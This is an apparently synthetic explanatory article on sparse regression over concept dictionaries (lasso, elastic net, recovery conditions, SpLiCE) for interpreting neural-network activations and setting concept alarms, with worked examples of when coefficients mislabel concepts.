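# Sparse coding over concept dictionaries: reading and monitoring a neural network's internal states

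## Activations, concept directions and sparse regression

Sparse coding over concept dictionaries describes a neural network's internal state in words that people understand. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a long vector of numbers. The method starts with a collection of directions in the space of these vectors, each representing a concept such as "gasoline" or "knife", and looks for a few whose weighted sum comes close to the network's vector. The weights estimate how much of each concept the state contains. Researchers have used the method on image models, language models and robot control policies, either to explain an output or to raise an alarm before a machine does something dangerous.

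A regression returns weights for any set of columns, sensible or not, so it can't establish that a weight labelled "gasoline" means gasoline. That depends on properties of the network and the collection of directions that the regression doesn't test.

### Activations and concept directions

A layer of a network consists of neurons, each of which outputs one number for a given input. The d numbers from one layer form the activation h, a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation at every layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the transformer's main activation as a running sum of the vector that first encodes the token and everything that the blocks of each layer have added to it so far. Since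 the network builds this activation by adding vectors, it is at least plausible that the activation can also be described as a sum of vectors that represent concepts.

Reading h one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. One possible reason is that a layer has only thousands of neurons, while a language model may handle millions of concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, each concept cannot have its own neuron. The network can still give each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, and let these directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This works only because few concepts are active on any one input. Their number must be far below the number of neurons, even though the total number of concepts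 is far above it.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network with at least as many dimensions as concepts can give each concept its own perpendicular direction. Rotating these directions together can make each neuron respond to several concepts, even though no two directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that a successful probe (a classifier trained on activations to detect one concept) is evidence that a direction exists, but does not show that the directions overlap.

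The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) adopts a formal version, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation and D is a matrix called the concept dictionary. Each column of D is a concept direction, or atom, of length 1, and the vector z holds one coefficient per atom. This version also assumes that the dictionary is overcomplete, with many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. The dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, must be small, and the support of z, the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, must have only a few members.

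Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak one, on which only some are. The evidence favours the weak version. A detector for a single concept can still work under the weak version, since it needs a direction only for its own concept. Sparse regression requires more, because it accounts for the whole activation at once. Any part of h without its own atom ends up either in the residual, h − Dz, or in the coefficients of atoms that point in roughly the same direction.

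The equation predates its use on neural networks. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory systems encode their input efficiently, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a version of this idea by learning a dictionary for natural images in which a few atoms suffice for each image. *Example Selection for Dictionary Learning* (Tsuchida and Cottrell, 2014) describes the learned atoms as small striped patches at various orientations, much like the patterns to which simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. Those atoms did not need names, but a concept dictionary attaches a word to each atom, and a good reconstruction does not establish that the word is correct.

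### Three ways to read one concept

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with "gasoline" in the direction (1, 0) and "diesel" in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The cosine between these directions is 0.8. Suppose the input is only about diesel, so that h = (0.8, 0.6).

The dot product of h with the gasoline direction is the estimate of gasoline that takes the least compute. It gives a high score of 0.8 even though gasoline is absent, because of interference from diesel, which accounts for the entire score.

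A linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples. If the examples mix the two fuels in all proportions, training can produce the weights (1, −4/3), which return 1 on pure gasoline and 0 on pure diesel. This vector is 53 degrees away from the gasoline direction, so the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that represents it in the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, which constrains how activations are composed, from linear accessibility, which constrains the probes. The probe learns to ignore diesel because its training examples contain diesel. Without diesel in those examples, nothing would push the weights away from (1, 0).

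The third reading fits both atoms jointly by finding the two coefficients whose weighted sum of the atoms reproduces h. The coefficients are 0 for gasoline and 1 for diesel. This method needs no labelled mixtures, but it does need diesel in the dictionary. Without the diesel atom, the best fit using gasoline alone has a coefficient of 0.8, the same misleading value as the dot product. Joint fitting therefore protects a coefficient against interference only from concepts in the dictionary.

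When there are more atoms than dimensions, joint fitting no longer has a unique solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concepts in two dimensions, their directions f₁ to f₅ spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. When f₁ and f₂ are both fully active, the dot product of h with each of them is 1.31, which is 1 plus the cosine of 72 degrees. The dot products with f₃, f₄ and f₅ are −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, so the largest in absolute value belongs to f₄, which is inactive. Solving for all the coefficients together worked for the two fuels, but here it gives two equations in five unknowns. These have infinitely many solutions, so the fit needs a rule for choosing among them.

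### The objective

The elastic net supplies such a rule. For a given activation h and dictionary D, it picks the z that minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ |zⱼ| + (λ₂/2) Σⱼ zⱼ²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative numbers that the user sets. The first term is half the squared length of the residual and rewards a close fit.

The second term adds λ₁ to the objective for every unit of coefficient, however small the coefficient is. The solution is sparse because an atom gets a coefficient of exactly zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit by less than λ₁ per unit. With λ₂ = 0, the objective is the lasso.

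The third term penalizes small coefficients very little and large ones heavily, but it never sets a coefficient to zero. It spreads weight over interchangeable atoms, because a coefficient of 1 on a single atom adds λ₂/2 to the objective, while coefficients of one half on two atoms add λ₂/4 in total. It also makes the objective strictly convex, which guarantees exactly one solution.

Statisticians designed this for another problem. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, had in mind studies that measure thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred tissue samples. Genes on the same biological pathway rise and fall together, and the lasso tends to keep one gene of such a group, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. They wanted the whole group. In the present use the activation takes the place of the measured outcome, the atoms take the place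 of the genes, and each of the d entries of h counts as one sample. (Their formula has no ½ in front of the first term, so their λ₁ is twice the one here.)

When the atoms are perpendicular to one another, the solution has a closed form. Write cⱼ for the dot product of h with atom dⱼ. Expanding the square, the terms that couple different atoms vanish, and what remains for each atom separately is

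½(1 + λ₂)zⱼ² − cⱼzⱼ + λ₁|zⱼ|

plus a constant. For positive zⱼ the slope is (1 + λ₂)zⱼ − cⱼ + λ₁, which is zero at zⱼ = (cⱼ − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂). This is a legitimate answer only if it is positive, that is, if cⱼ exceeds λ₁. The case of negative zⱼ is the mirror image, and when |cⱼ| is at most λ₁ the minimum lies at zero. So

zⱼ = S(cⱼ, λ₁)/(1 + λ₂)

where S, the soft-thresholding function, moves its first argument towards zero by λ₁ and stops at zero.

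Both penalties shrink the coefficients. If a concept is fully present, with cⱼ = 1, and both penalties are 0.1, its coefficient is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Zou and Hastie regard this double shrinkage as a defect and undo part of it by multiplying the solution by 1 + λ₂, which gives 0.9. Doubling the length of h without changing λ₁ more than doubles the coefficients of the active atoms. Interpreting an alarm threshold such as 0.6 therefore requires knowing the two penalties, the rescaling and the normalisation of h.

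No closed form covers atoms that overlap, but a simple condition still holds at the solution. As You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, prove (in slightly different notation), every coefficient satisfies

λ₂zⱼ = S(dⱼ · r, λ₁), with r = h − Dz

when λ₂ is positive. The coefficient is again a thresholded dot product, now with the residual r instead of with h. An atom may point almost straight along h and still get zero, if other atoms have already accounted for what it would explain.

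### Computing the coefficients

The standard algorithm is coordinate descent, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, developed for the lasso and the elastic net among other penalties. It reduces the overlapping case to a series of one-atom problems:

1. Set all coefficients to zero.
2. Take one atom and subtract from h the current contributions of all the others. The remainder is the partial residual.
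3. Compute the dot product of the atom with the partial residual, soft-threshold it at λ₁ and divide by 1 + λ₂. This is the atom's new coefficient.
4. Go on to the next atom, and sweep through the dictionary until the coefficients stop changing.

In the two-fuel example, both penalties are 0.1 and gasoline is updated first. Gasoline gets a coefficient of 0.64 because the other coefficients are still zero, and diesel then gets 0.36. The coefficients for gasoline and diesel are 0.38 and 0.54 after the second sweep, 0.24 and 0.64 after the third, and 0.09 and 0.75 at convergence. A monitor that stopped early to save time would therefore report a large gasoline coefficient. The final 0.09 is also wrong, but this is because the elastic net spreads weight across similar atoms, not because of a computational error. The lasso with the same λ₁ gives 0 for gasoline and 0.9 for diesel.

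In practice, one often wants solutions for a range of penalties. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) describes running coordinate descent for a sequence of λ₁ values. Each solution can serve as the starting point for the next.

Sweeping through a dictionary of many thousands of atoms wastes computation when almost all of their final coefficients are zero, so an active-set solver works on a small subset. The version by You and colleagues starts from a guessed subset and solves the elastic net on those atoms alone. It then computes the residual and takes its dot product with every atom in the dictionary. The atoms whose dot products exceed λ₁ in absolute value form the next subset. If that subset contains no new atoms, the solution is final. Each round that adds an atom lowers the objective, so no subset can recur and the procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

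The same check shows whether enlarging the dictionary can change existing readings. Adding an atom changes the solution if the absolute value of its dot product with the current residual exceeds λ₁, and otherwise changes nothing. Adding "Tuesday" to a dictionary of workshop hazards will probably leave the gasoline coefficient the same, but adding "diesel" may change it.

Orthogonal matching pursuit replaces the penalties with a fixed number of atoms, k, chosen by the user. The algorithm picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with h and fits its coefficient by least squares. It then picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the residual, refits all the chosen coefficients together, and repeats this step until it has k atoms. Tsuchida and Cottrell list it among the approximations to the problem of finding the best k atoms, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known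 algorithm solves it efficiently in general. With no penalty to shrink the coefficients, the algorithm picks diesel first on the diesel activation and gives it a coefficient of 1. Its weakness is that it never removes an atom it has picked, even if the concept is absent. If two perpendicular concepts are both active at strength 1, each has a dot product of 1 with h, but an absent concept with a cosine of 0.6 to both has a dot product of 1.2, so the algorithm picks it first.

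Many systems require every coefficient to be nonnegative. *Supervised Deep Sparse Coding Networks* (Sun, Nasrabadi and Tran, 2017) uses the elastic net with this constraint. The algorithm changes only in the thresholding step, which sets every value below λ₁ to zero, including all negative values. The constraint keeps the output readable and can also prevent errors. In the pentagon, f₁ + f₂ equals −1.62 times f₄. The lasso selects f₄ because the absolute value of its coefficient is 1.62, while the coefficients on f₁ and f₂ add up to 2. It therefore reports a large negative amount of an inactive concept and misses both active ones. With nonnegative coefficients, the solution for small λ₁ is close to 1 on f₁ and 1 on f₂. The drawback is that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" need an atom each, even if the network stores them as the two ends of a single direction.

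All of these solvers run a new optimisation for each activation, which is slow when a model produces millions of them. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a small trained network to compute the coefficients in one pass.

### Two atoms for one concept

Suppose a robot's dictionary contains both "knife" and "blade", and the network represents them identically, so the two atoms are the same vector. Suppose the current activation equals that vector, so the concept is fully present. An alarm is set to go off when the "knife" coefficient exceeds 0.6.

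The fit depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, because moving weight from one atom to the other leaves Dz unchanged. The lasso penalty also depends only on the sum, as long as neither coefficient is negative. With λ₁ = 0.1 the best sum is 0.9, and every nonnegative split of 0.9 between the atoms is equally good, so the split returned depends on the solver. Coordinate descent from zero gives all the weight to whichever atom comes first. That atom's update sets its coefficient to 0.9. The second atom's dot product with the residual is then 0.1, so the threshold sets its coefficient to zero, and swapping the two atoms' columns in the dictionary is enough to switch the alarm off.

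The elastic net has a single solution, so by symmetry both copies get the same coefficient z. Minimising over z gives z = (1 − λ₁)/(2 + λ₂), which is 0.43 when both penalties are 0.1 and approaches one half as they shrink to zero.

| Dictionary and method (penalties 0.1) | "knife" | "blade" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" alone, elastic net | 0.82 | – | 0.82 |
| Both atoms, lasso, "knife" first | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
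| Both atoms, lasso, "blade" first | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both atoms, elastic net | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

So the alarm on one label fires with the smaller dictionary but not after somebody adds a synonym, although the activation has not changed. An alarm on the sum fires in every row. Zou and Hastie wanted weight to spread across related genes so that a whole pathway would show up together, but here the same spreading keeps the single label below its threshold.

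*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the entries of the dictionary come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one. Directions estimated from real activations are likely to behave this way, so exact ties between solutions should be rare. But ties can occur even without identical atoms. In Tibshirani's example, one column is the average of two others, and two standard algorithms return solutions with different supports. The coefficient of the average column can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.25. Even then, all lasso solutions give the same reconstruction and the same sum of absolute coefficients, and no coefficient is positive in one solution and negative in another. Tibshirani also shows that as λ₂ approaches zero, the elastic net almost always converges to the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients,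 so a tiny λ₂ mainly serves to break ties.

For two atoms that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie prove that coefficients of the same sign differ by at most an amount proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the cosine between the atoms. The bound goes to zero as ρ approaches 1, but it is loose. At ρ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.1, the factor is still 1.4, which is too large to rule out a very uneven split between the two coefficients when the activation has length 1.

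Summing the coefficients of related atoms fixes the alarm, but the sum doesn't distinguish between those atoms, and somebody has to decide which ones to group. The decision is easy for "knife" and "blade". But in the example above, "gasoline" (0.09) and "diesel" (0.75) add up to 0.84, which is a fair reading of "fuel" but doesn't help anyone who needs to know which fuel it is.

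## When sparse regression selects the right concepts

The "knife" and "blade" atoms were the same vector, so no method could have told them apart. Sparse regression can also select the wrong concept when all the atoms are distinct and the fit is perfect. This can happen even in the most favourable case, where the activation h is a weighted sum of a few dictionary atoms, plus at most a little noise.

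Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three atoms: red (1, 0), apple (0, 1) and cherry (0.8, 0.6). The input shows a red apple, and the layer's activation vector is h = red + apple = (1, 1). The dot product of h with each atom is 1 for red, 1 for apple and 1.4 for cherry, so cherry ranks first even though it is absent from the input.

Joint fitting does not remove this interference here, because three atoms in two dimensions allow infinitely many exact decompositions. If cherry has the coefficient c, then red must have 1 − 0.8c and apple 1 − 0.6c. The sum of absolute coefficients is 2 − 0.4c for c between 0 and 1.25, so it falls as c rises. Beyond 1.25 the red coefficient turns negative and the sum rises again. The minimum is therefore 1.25 cherry + 0.25 apple, with a sum of 1.5, while the true decomposition, red + apple, has a sum of 2. The lasso approaches this minimum as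 λ₁ goes to zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks cherry first, reaches the same solution.

The residual is zero and no coefficient is negative, so neither the quality of the fit nor a nonnegativity constraint would reveal the mistake.

### Uniqueness and coherence

*Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives a condition under which the true decomposition is the sparsest, for an arbitrary dictionary. The condition depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different decompositions z and z′ both reproduce h exactly, then D(z − z′) = 0, so the number of nonzero entries in z − z′ is at least the spark. That number is also at most the total number of nonzero entries in z and z′. So if z has fewer nonzero entries than half the spark, z′ must have more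 than half, which makes z the unique sparsest decomposition.

In the example the spark is 3, because any two of the atoms are linearly independent but all three together are not. The guarantee covers only activations with one active atom, and h has two. Counting atoms can't identify the true decomposition of h, because h can be written with two atoms in three ways: apple + red (the true one), 1.25 cherry + 0.25 apple, and 1.67 cherry − 0.33 red.

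Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through its subsets, which is infeasible. The coherence μ needs only pairs of atoms, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Take p atoms of length 1 and write their dot products in a table. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in absolute value. If (p − 1)μ is below 1, every diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, and this makes the atoms independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a decomposition with k active atoms is the unique sparsest one if

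k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

This inequality cannot hold with many concepts active at once if the dictionary contains even one close pair. With μ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.125, so again only one concept can be active.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, point out that the coherence bound can guarantee uniqueness for far fewer active atoms than the spark does. A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions cannot have a coherence much below 1/√d, so the bound never covers more than about √d/2 active atoms. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that limit is 32 concepts, and reaching it requires atoms spread as evenly as possible. For atoms drawn at random, the spark is almost surely d + 1, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 2,048 active atoms.

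The vectors in concept dictionaries are far from evenly spread. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) prunes its vocabulary so that no two concept vectors have a cosine above 0.9, and recommends descriptions of roughly 10 to 30 concepts. A coherence of 0.9 guarantees uniqueness only for descriptions that use a single concept. The longer descriptions may still be right, but the coherence bound doesn't guarantee it.

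### Tropp's exact recovery condition

A sharper test looks at the particular atoms that are active. Write A for the matrix whose columns are the active atoms, and A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ for its pseudo-inverse. For any other atom dⱼ, the vector A⁺dⱼ holds the coefficients of the least-squares fit of dⱼ by the active atoms. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proves that if

‖A⁺dⱼ‖₁ < 1 for every inactive atom dⱼ

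where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, then the sparsest decomposition is unique, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and the smallest-absolute-sum method find it.

The condition rules out inactive atoms that the active ones can approximate too well. Cherry equals 0.8 red + 0.6 apple, so its coefficients sum to 1.4 and the condition fails. This matters because one unit of cherry adds only 1 to the absolute sum in the objective and replaces red and apple coefficients that add 1.4.

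With a third neuron in the layer, cherry can move to (0.5, 0.3, 0.81), which has length 1 to two decimals, while red becomes (1, 0, 0) and apple (0, 1, 0). The best fit of cherry by red and apple has coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8, so the condition holds. The dot products with h = (1, 1, 0) are now 1, 1 and 0.8, so even the simplest reading ranks cherry last. The coherence is 0.5, for which the earlier bound still covers only one active atom, but the regression succeeds here with two.

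High coherence alone does not make the condition fail, either. Suppose all three atoms had a cosine of 0.8 with one another. Fitting the third with the first two would give coefficients of 0.44 each, with a sum of 0.89. Cherry makes the condition fail in two dimensions because it overlaps with both red and apple, which do not overlap with each other. Concepts that combine several simpler ones are likely to have this pattern.

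When the test fails, a method may still find the right atoms for some mixtures. In the two-neuron layer, orthogonal matching pursuit picks cherry first only if the amount of apple is between one third and two times the amount of red; outside that range it finds the right atoms. The smallest-absolute-sum method fails for every mixture with positive amounts of red and apple, because replacing them with cherry lowers the sum until one of them reaches zero.

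Nobody knows the active atoms in advance, so Tropp also gives a bound that covers every set of m atoms. It uses the cumulative coherence μ₁(m), the largest total overlap between one atom and m others, and requires μ₁(m − 1) + μ₁(m) < 1. In his example, neighbouring atoms in a sequence have a dot product of 1/5, atoms two places apart 1/25, and so on. The coherence bound covers only two active atoms in this dictionary, while the cumulative bound covers any finite number. A dictionary with near-synonyms still fails the requirement for m = 2, because a single pair with a cosine of 0.9 makes μ₁(1) equal to 0.9.

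### The irrepresentable condition and the elastic net

Tropp's theorem concerns exact decompositions. The lasso keeps λ₁ above zero and leaves a residual even when h contains no noise, and this residual decides which atoms enter. Suppose the lasso has found the right atoms, and let s be the vector of the signs of their coefficients. At the solution each active atom has a dot product of λ₁, with the matching sign, with the residual r. Since r is a combination of the active atoms, it must be λ₁A(AᵀA)⁻¹s. An inactive atom stays at zero if its dot product with r is at most λ₁ in absolute value. Dividing by λ₁ and asking for a strict inequality gives

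|dⱼᵀA(AᵀA)⁻¹s| < 1 for every inactive atom dⱼ

which is the irrepresentable condition. In the two-neuron layer with λ₁ = 0.1, the correct atoms would leave a residual of (0.1, 0.1). Its dot product with cherry is 0.14, so cherry enters. With three neurons the dot product is 0.08, and cherry stays out. Because λ₁ has cancelled, retuning it cannot repair a violation.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the true variables as the number of samples grows. If it fails, more data may not help. A single activation h has a fixed number of samples, its d entries, so more data is not available. Meinshausen and Yu (2008), in *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, warn that the condition is easily violated.

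Unlike Tropp's condition, this one depends on the signs of the coefficients. For h = red − apple, cherry's overlaps partly cancel (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2), and the lasso finds the right atoms. Requiring the inequality to hold for every combination of signs gives back Tropp's sum. Concept coefficients usually stand for amounts, so they are all positive, and the overlaps don't cancel when an inactive atom overlaps positively with every active one.

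A nonnegativity constraint removes the absolute value from the left-hand side of the condition. *Variable Selection and Regularization via Arbitrary Rectangle-range Generalized Elastic Net* (2021) observes that this makes the condition easier to satisfy. The change explains the pentagon example in the previous section, where f₁ and f₂ were active and the lasso reported f₄. The expression for f₄ is −1.24, which is too large in absolute value but satisfies the condition once the absolute value is removed. The value for cherry is positive, at 1.4, so the constraint does not help there.

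The same derivation works for the elastic net. With the true coefficients of the active atoms in the vector z, the condition becomes

|dⱼᵀA(AᵀA + λ₂I)⁻¹(s + (λ₂/λ₁)z)| < 1 for every inactive atom dⱼ

where I is the identity matrix. The penalties no longer cancel, and the amounts of the concepts matter as well as their signs. Jia and Yu (2010), in *On Model Selection Consistency of the Elastic Net When p≫n*, credit Yuan and Lin with the theorem that, for a fixed number of variables, the elastic net consistently selects the true ones if and only if some suitable choice of penalties satisfies this kind of condition. According to *The adaptive Gril estimator with a diverging number of parameters* (2013), Jia and Yu also showed that it is weaker than the lasso's. One direction is easy to see: a dictionary that passes the lasso's test passes this one too if λ₂ is small enough.

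The requirement that λ₂ be small enough can be strict. For h = red + apple, the left-hand side is Tropp's sum multiplied by (1 + λ₂/λ₁)/(1 + λ₂). In the three-neuron layer, with both penalties at 0.1, that is 0.8 × 2/1.1 = 1.45, and cherry receives a small false coefficient that the lasso would set to zero. With λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ must be below 0.029 to keep cherry's coefficient at zero. In the two-neuron layer, no choice of penalties works, because the multiplier is at least 1 whenever λ₁ is small enough for red and apple to keep nonzero coefficients.

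| | Cherry at (0.8, 0.6) | Cherry at (0.5, 0.3, 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Active atoms covered by the coherence bound | 1 | 1 |
| Tropp's sum for cherry | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Lasso, λ₁ = 0.1: red, apple, cherry | 0, 0.19, 1.19 | 0.90, 0.90, 0 |
| Elastic net, both penalties 0.1: red, apple, cherry | 0.23, 0.38, 0.81 | 0.79, 0.80, 0.06 |

*Sign Consistency of the Generalized Elastic Net Estimator* (2021) reports that, for very large dictionaries, Jia and Yu's guarantee also needs the number of samples, here the number of dimensions d, to grow faster than q log(p − q), where q is the number of active atoms and p the total number of atoms. The required d therefore grows roughly linearly with q but only logarithmically with p. Because this condition only describes growth rates, it can't be used to determine whether a particular layer is wide enough.

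### Noise and approximate sparsity

Real activations are not exact sums of a few atoms. Tropp proves that the vectors that are exact sums of fewer than d atoms have total volume zero, so a randomly chosen vector is almost surely not one of them, and he calls the assumption of exact sparsity academic. It therefore matters how much noise the selection can tolerate. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note that finding sparse representations is generally unstable under noise, but show that it is stable when the representation is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable.

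The margin in the irrepresentable condition determines how much noise the lasso tolerates. In the three-neuron layer the expression for cherry is 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2. If noise changes h to (1, 1, ε) and λ₁ = 0.1, the dot product of cherry with the residual becomes 0.08 + 0.81ε, so the lasso selects cherry once ε exceeds 0.025. Raising λ₁ to 0.5 increases the tolerance to 0.12, but it also shrinks the coefficients of red and apple from 0.9 to 0.5, and a concept whose true amount is below 0.5 gets a coefficient of zero.

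Tropp still bounds the reconstruction error for arbitrary vectors. If μ₁(m) is at most 1/3, the error of orthogonal matching pursuit with m atoms is at most √(1 + 6m) times the smallest error possible with m atoms. For ten atoms the factor is 7.8. Tropp recommends reading the result qualitatively. It limits the error of Dz but doesn't guarantee that the selected atoms are the right ones.

### A concept missing from the dictionary

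All of these conditions assume that the active concepts are in the dictionary. If red is deleted from the two-neuron example, leaving apple and cherry, the only exact decomposition of (1, 1) is 1.25 cherry + 0.25 apple, the same result as with the full dictionary. Red's share still goes to cherry, and someone reading the output could not tell whether the dictionary lacked red or the regression failed to select it.

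The three-neuron layer isolates the effect of a missing atom, because the full dictionary worked there. With red deleted, least squares on the remaining atoms gives 0.83 apple and 0.55 cherry, although cherry is absent from the input. The error comes entirely from deleting red, since two atoms with a cosine of 0.3 are not hard to separate.

In general, if the activation contains an amount a of a concept with direction m that has no atom, least squares on the atoms in A returns

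z + aA⁺m

where z holds the true coefficients. The missing concept is charged to its neighbours in the proportions that best imitate it. In two dimensions red equals 1.25 cherry − 0.75 apple. Deleting it therefore adds 1.25 to cherry and takes 0.75 from apple, so the reading for a concept that is both present and correctly represented falls from 1 to 0.25. The penalties change the numbers and leave the mechanism in place.

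The residual sometimes reveals this. With three neurons, it contains 36 per cent of the squared length of h, which is large enough to suggest a problem. With two, it is zero, because two independent atoms can reproduce any point in the plane. An overcomplete dictionary normally spans the whole activation space, so it can reproduce any activation exactly if enough coefficients are allowed to be nonzero. A small residual is therefore better evidence of coverage when it is achieved with few atoms, but the decomposition can still be wrong, as it is in the two-neuron example.

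### Stability and shrinkage

The elastic net has one guarantee that needs no assumption about the dictionary. If h changes to h′, the coefficient vector changes from z to z′ by at most

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖h − h′‖/(2√λ₂)

To derive it, write Δ for z − z′ and δ for h − h′. At the solution for h,

Dᵀ(h − Dz) − λ₂z = λ₁g

where g holds the slope of the absolute value at each coefficient: 1 for a positive coefficient, −1 for a negative one, and some number between them for a zero. The solution for h′ satisfies the same equation with its own slopes g′. Subtracting the second equation from the first and taking the dot product with Δ gives

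DΔ · δ − ‖DΔ‖² − λ₂‖Δ‖² = λ₁(g − g′) · Δ

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the slope of the absolute value never falls as the coefficient rises. So λ₂‖Δ‖² is at most DΔ · δ − ‖DΔ‖². If t is the length of DΔ, that expression is at most t‖δ‖ − t², which has a maximum value of ‖δ‖²/4. Dividing by λ₂ and taking the square root gives the bound. The argument also holds for nonnegative coefficients, because the slopes in the optimality conditions that Sun and colleagues state for that case also never fall as the coefficient rises.

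With λ₂ = 0.1, the factor 1/(2√λ₂) is 1.58. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.999 are 0.045 apart. If h moves from the first atom to the second, the lasso with λ₁ = 0.1 switches its coefficients from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9), a jump of 1.27, while the elastic net's coefficients move by at most 1.58 × 0.045 = 0.07. The elastic net therefore prevents labels from flickering when a monitor reads a slowly changing activation many times a second.

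A stable answer can still be wrong. In the two-neuron layer, the elastic net with both penalties at 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.81 for cherry and 0.23 for red. A disturbance of length 0.05 can move the coefficient vector by at most 0.08, so for every activation within 0.05 of h, cherry stays above 0.72, red stays below 0.32, and the answer stays wrong. A larger λ₂ tightens the bound but doesn't improve the ranking. As λ₂ grows, each coefficient approaches S(dⱼ · h, λ₁)/λ₂, the thresholded dot product divided by a constant, so the ranking returns to the dot-product reading that put cherry first at the start.

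The amount by which the penalties shrink a correct coefficient depends on the other active concepts. For active atoms the lasso subtracts λ₁(AᵀA)⁻¹s from the true coefficients. When λ₁ is 0.1, two perpendicular concepts each lose 0.1, while two active concepts with a cosine of 0.8 each lose only 0.056. A concept that loses more therefore needs a slightly larger true coefficient to reach the same alarm threshold. Refitting the selected atoms by least squares without penalties removes the shrinkage. In the three-neuron layer, refitting the lasso's selection returns 1 for red and 1 for apple. Refitting does not correct wrong labels, so with two neurons it returns 1.25 for cherry and 0.25 for apple.

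### Conditions for a coefficient to mean its label

Bhalla and colleagues list conditions sufficient for a sparse decomposition to exist, linearity and sparsity among them, and stress that they do not claim the conditions hold exactly. For a coefficient to mean its label, more has to be true:

1. Linearity. The network represents the concepts by adding their directions, each in proportion to its amount, so that h equals Dz plus a small error. Concepts that trace a curve or form a hierarchy may not fit this description.

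2. Sparsity. Only a few concepts are active in any one activation. How many the regression can handle depends on the dictionary, and the coherence bound is a pessimistic estimate.

3. Coverage. Every concept that contributes to h and overlaps with the labelled atom has an atom of its own. Otherwise part of its amount goes to the labelled atom.

4. Low enough coherence. The active atoms cannot imitate an inactive one with coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1 or more. Near-synonyms violate this and need merging, or a coefficient summed over the group.

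5. Correctly estimated directions. Each atom points where the network actually represents the concept. If the atom for red is (0.96, 0.28), an error of 16 degrees, an activation that contains only red gets a coefficient of −0.29 for apple. For dictionaries learned without labels there is the further question of identifiability, whether the data determine the directions at all.

6. Comparable scale. The atoms have equal length, and the activations and penalties are the same whenever anyone compares coefficients with a fixed threshold. As Bruckstein and colleagues explain, the absolute-value penalty favours long atoms, because they need smaller coefficients. Doubling the length of cherry in the three-neuron layer raises its sum from 0.8 to 1.6, and the lasso then selects it.

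7. Use by the network. The direction affects what the network does next, in the way the label suggests. The regression sees only h, so testing this requires an intervention, such as steering along the direction and observing the output.

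## Describing image embeddings in words: SpLiCE

A concept dictionary needs a direction for every concept, and training a probe for each of 15,000 concepts would require labelled examples of them all. SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings; Bhalla et al., 2024) instead takes its directions from a model that already places words and images in the same space.

That model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector called an embedding. Training on captioned images pushes the embeddings of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The embedding of the word "dog" should therefore point in roughly the same direction as the embeddings of dog photographs, so it can serve as the atom for "dog". In SpLiCE, the activation h is CLIP's embedding of an image, and the columns of D come from embeddings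 of words. Each embedding has 512 numbers in the version of CLIP that Bhalla and colleagues mainly used.

### From captions to coefficients

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that would suit any task. They took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party", from the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They pruned near-synonyms at a cosine of 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings. This second filter removes some atoms that combine simpler concepts, like cherry in the previous section, but it doesn't remove single words that do so.

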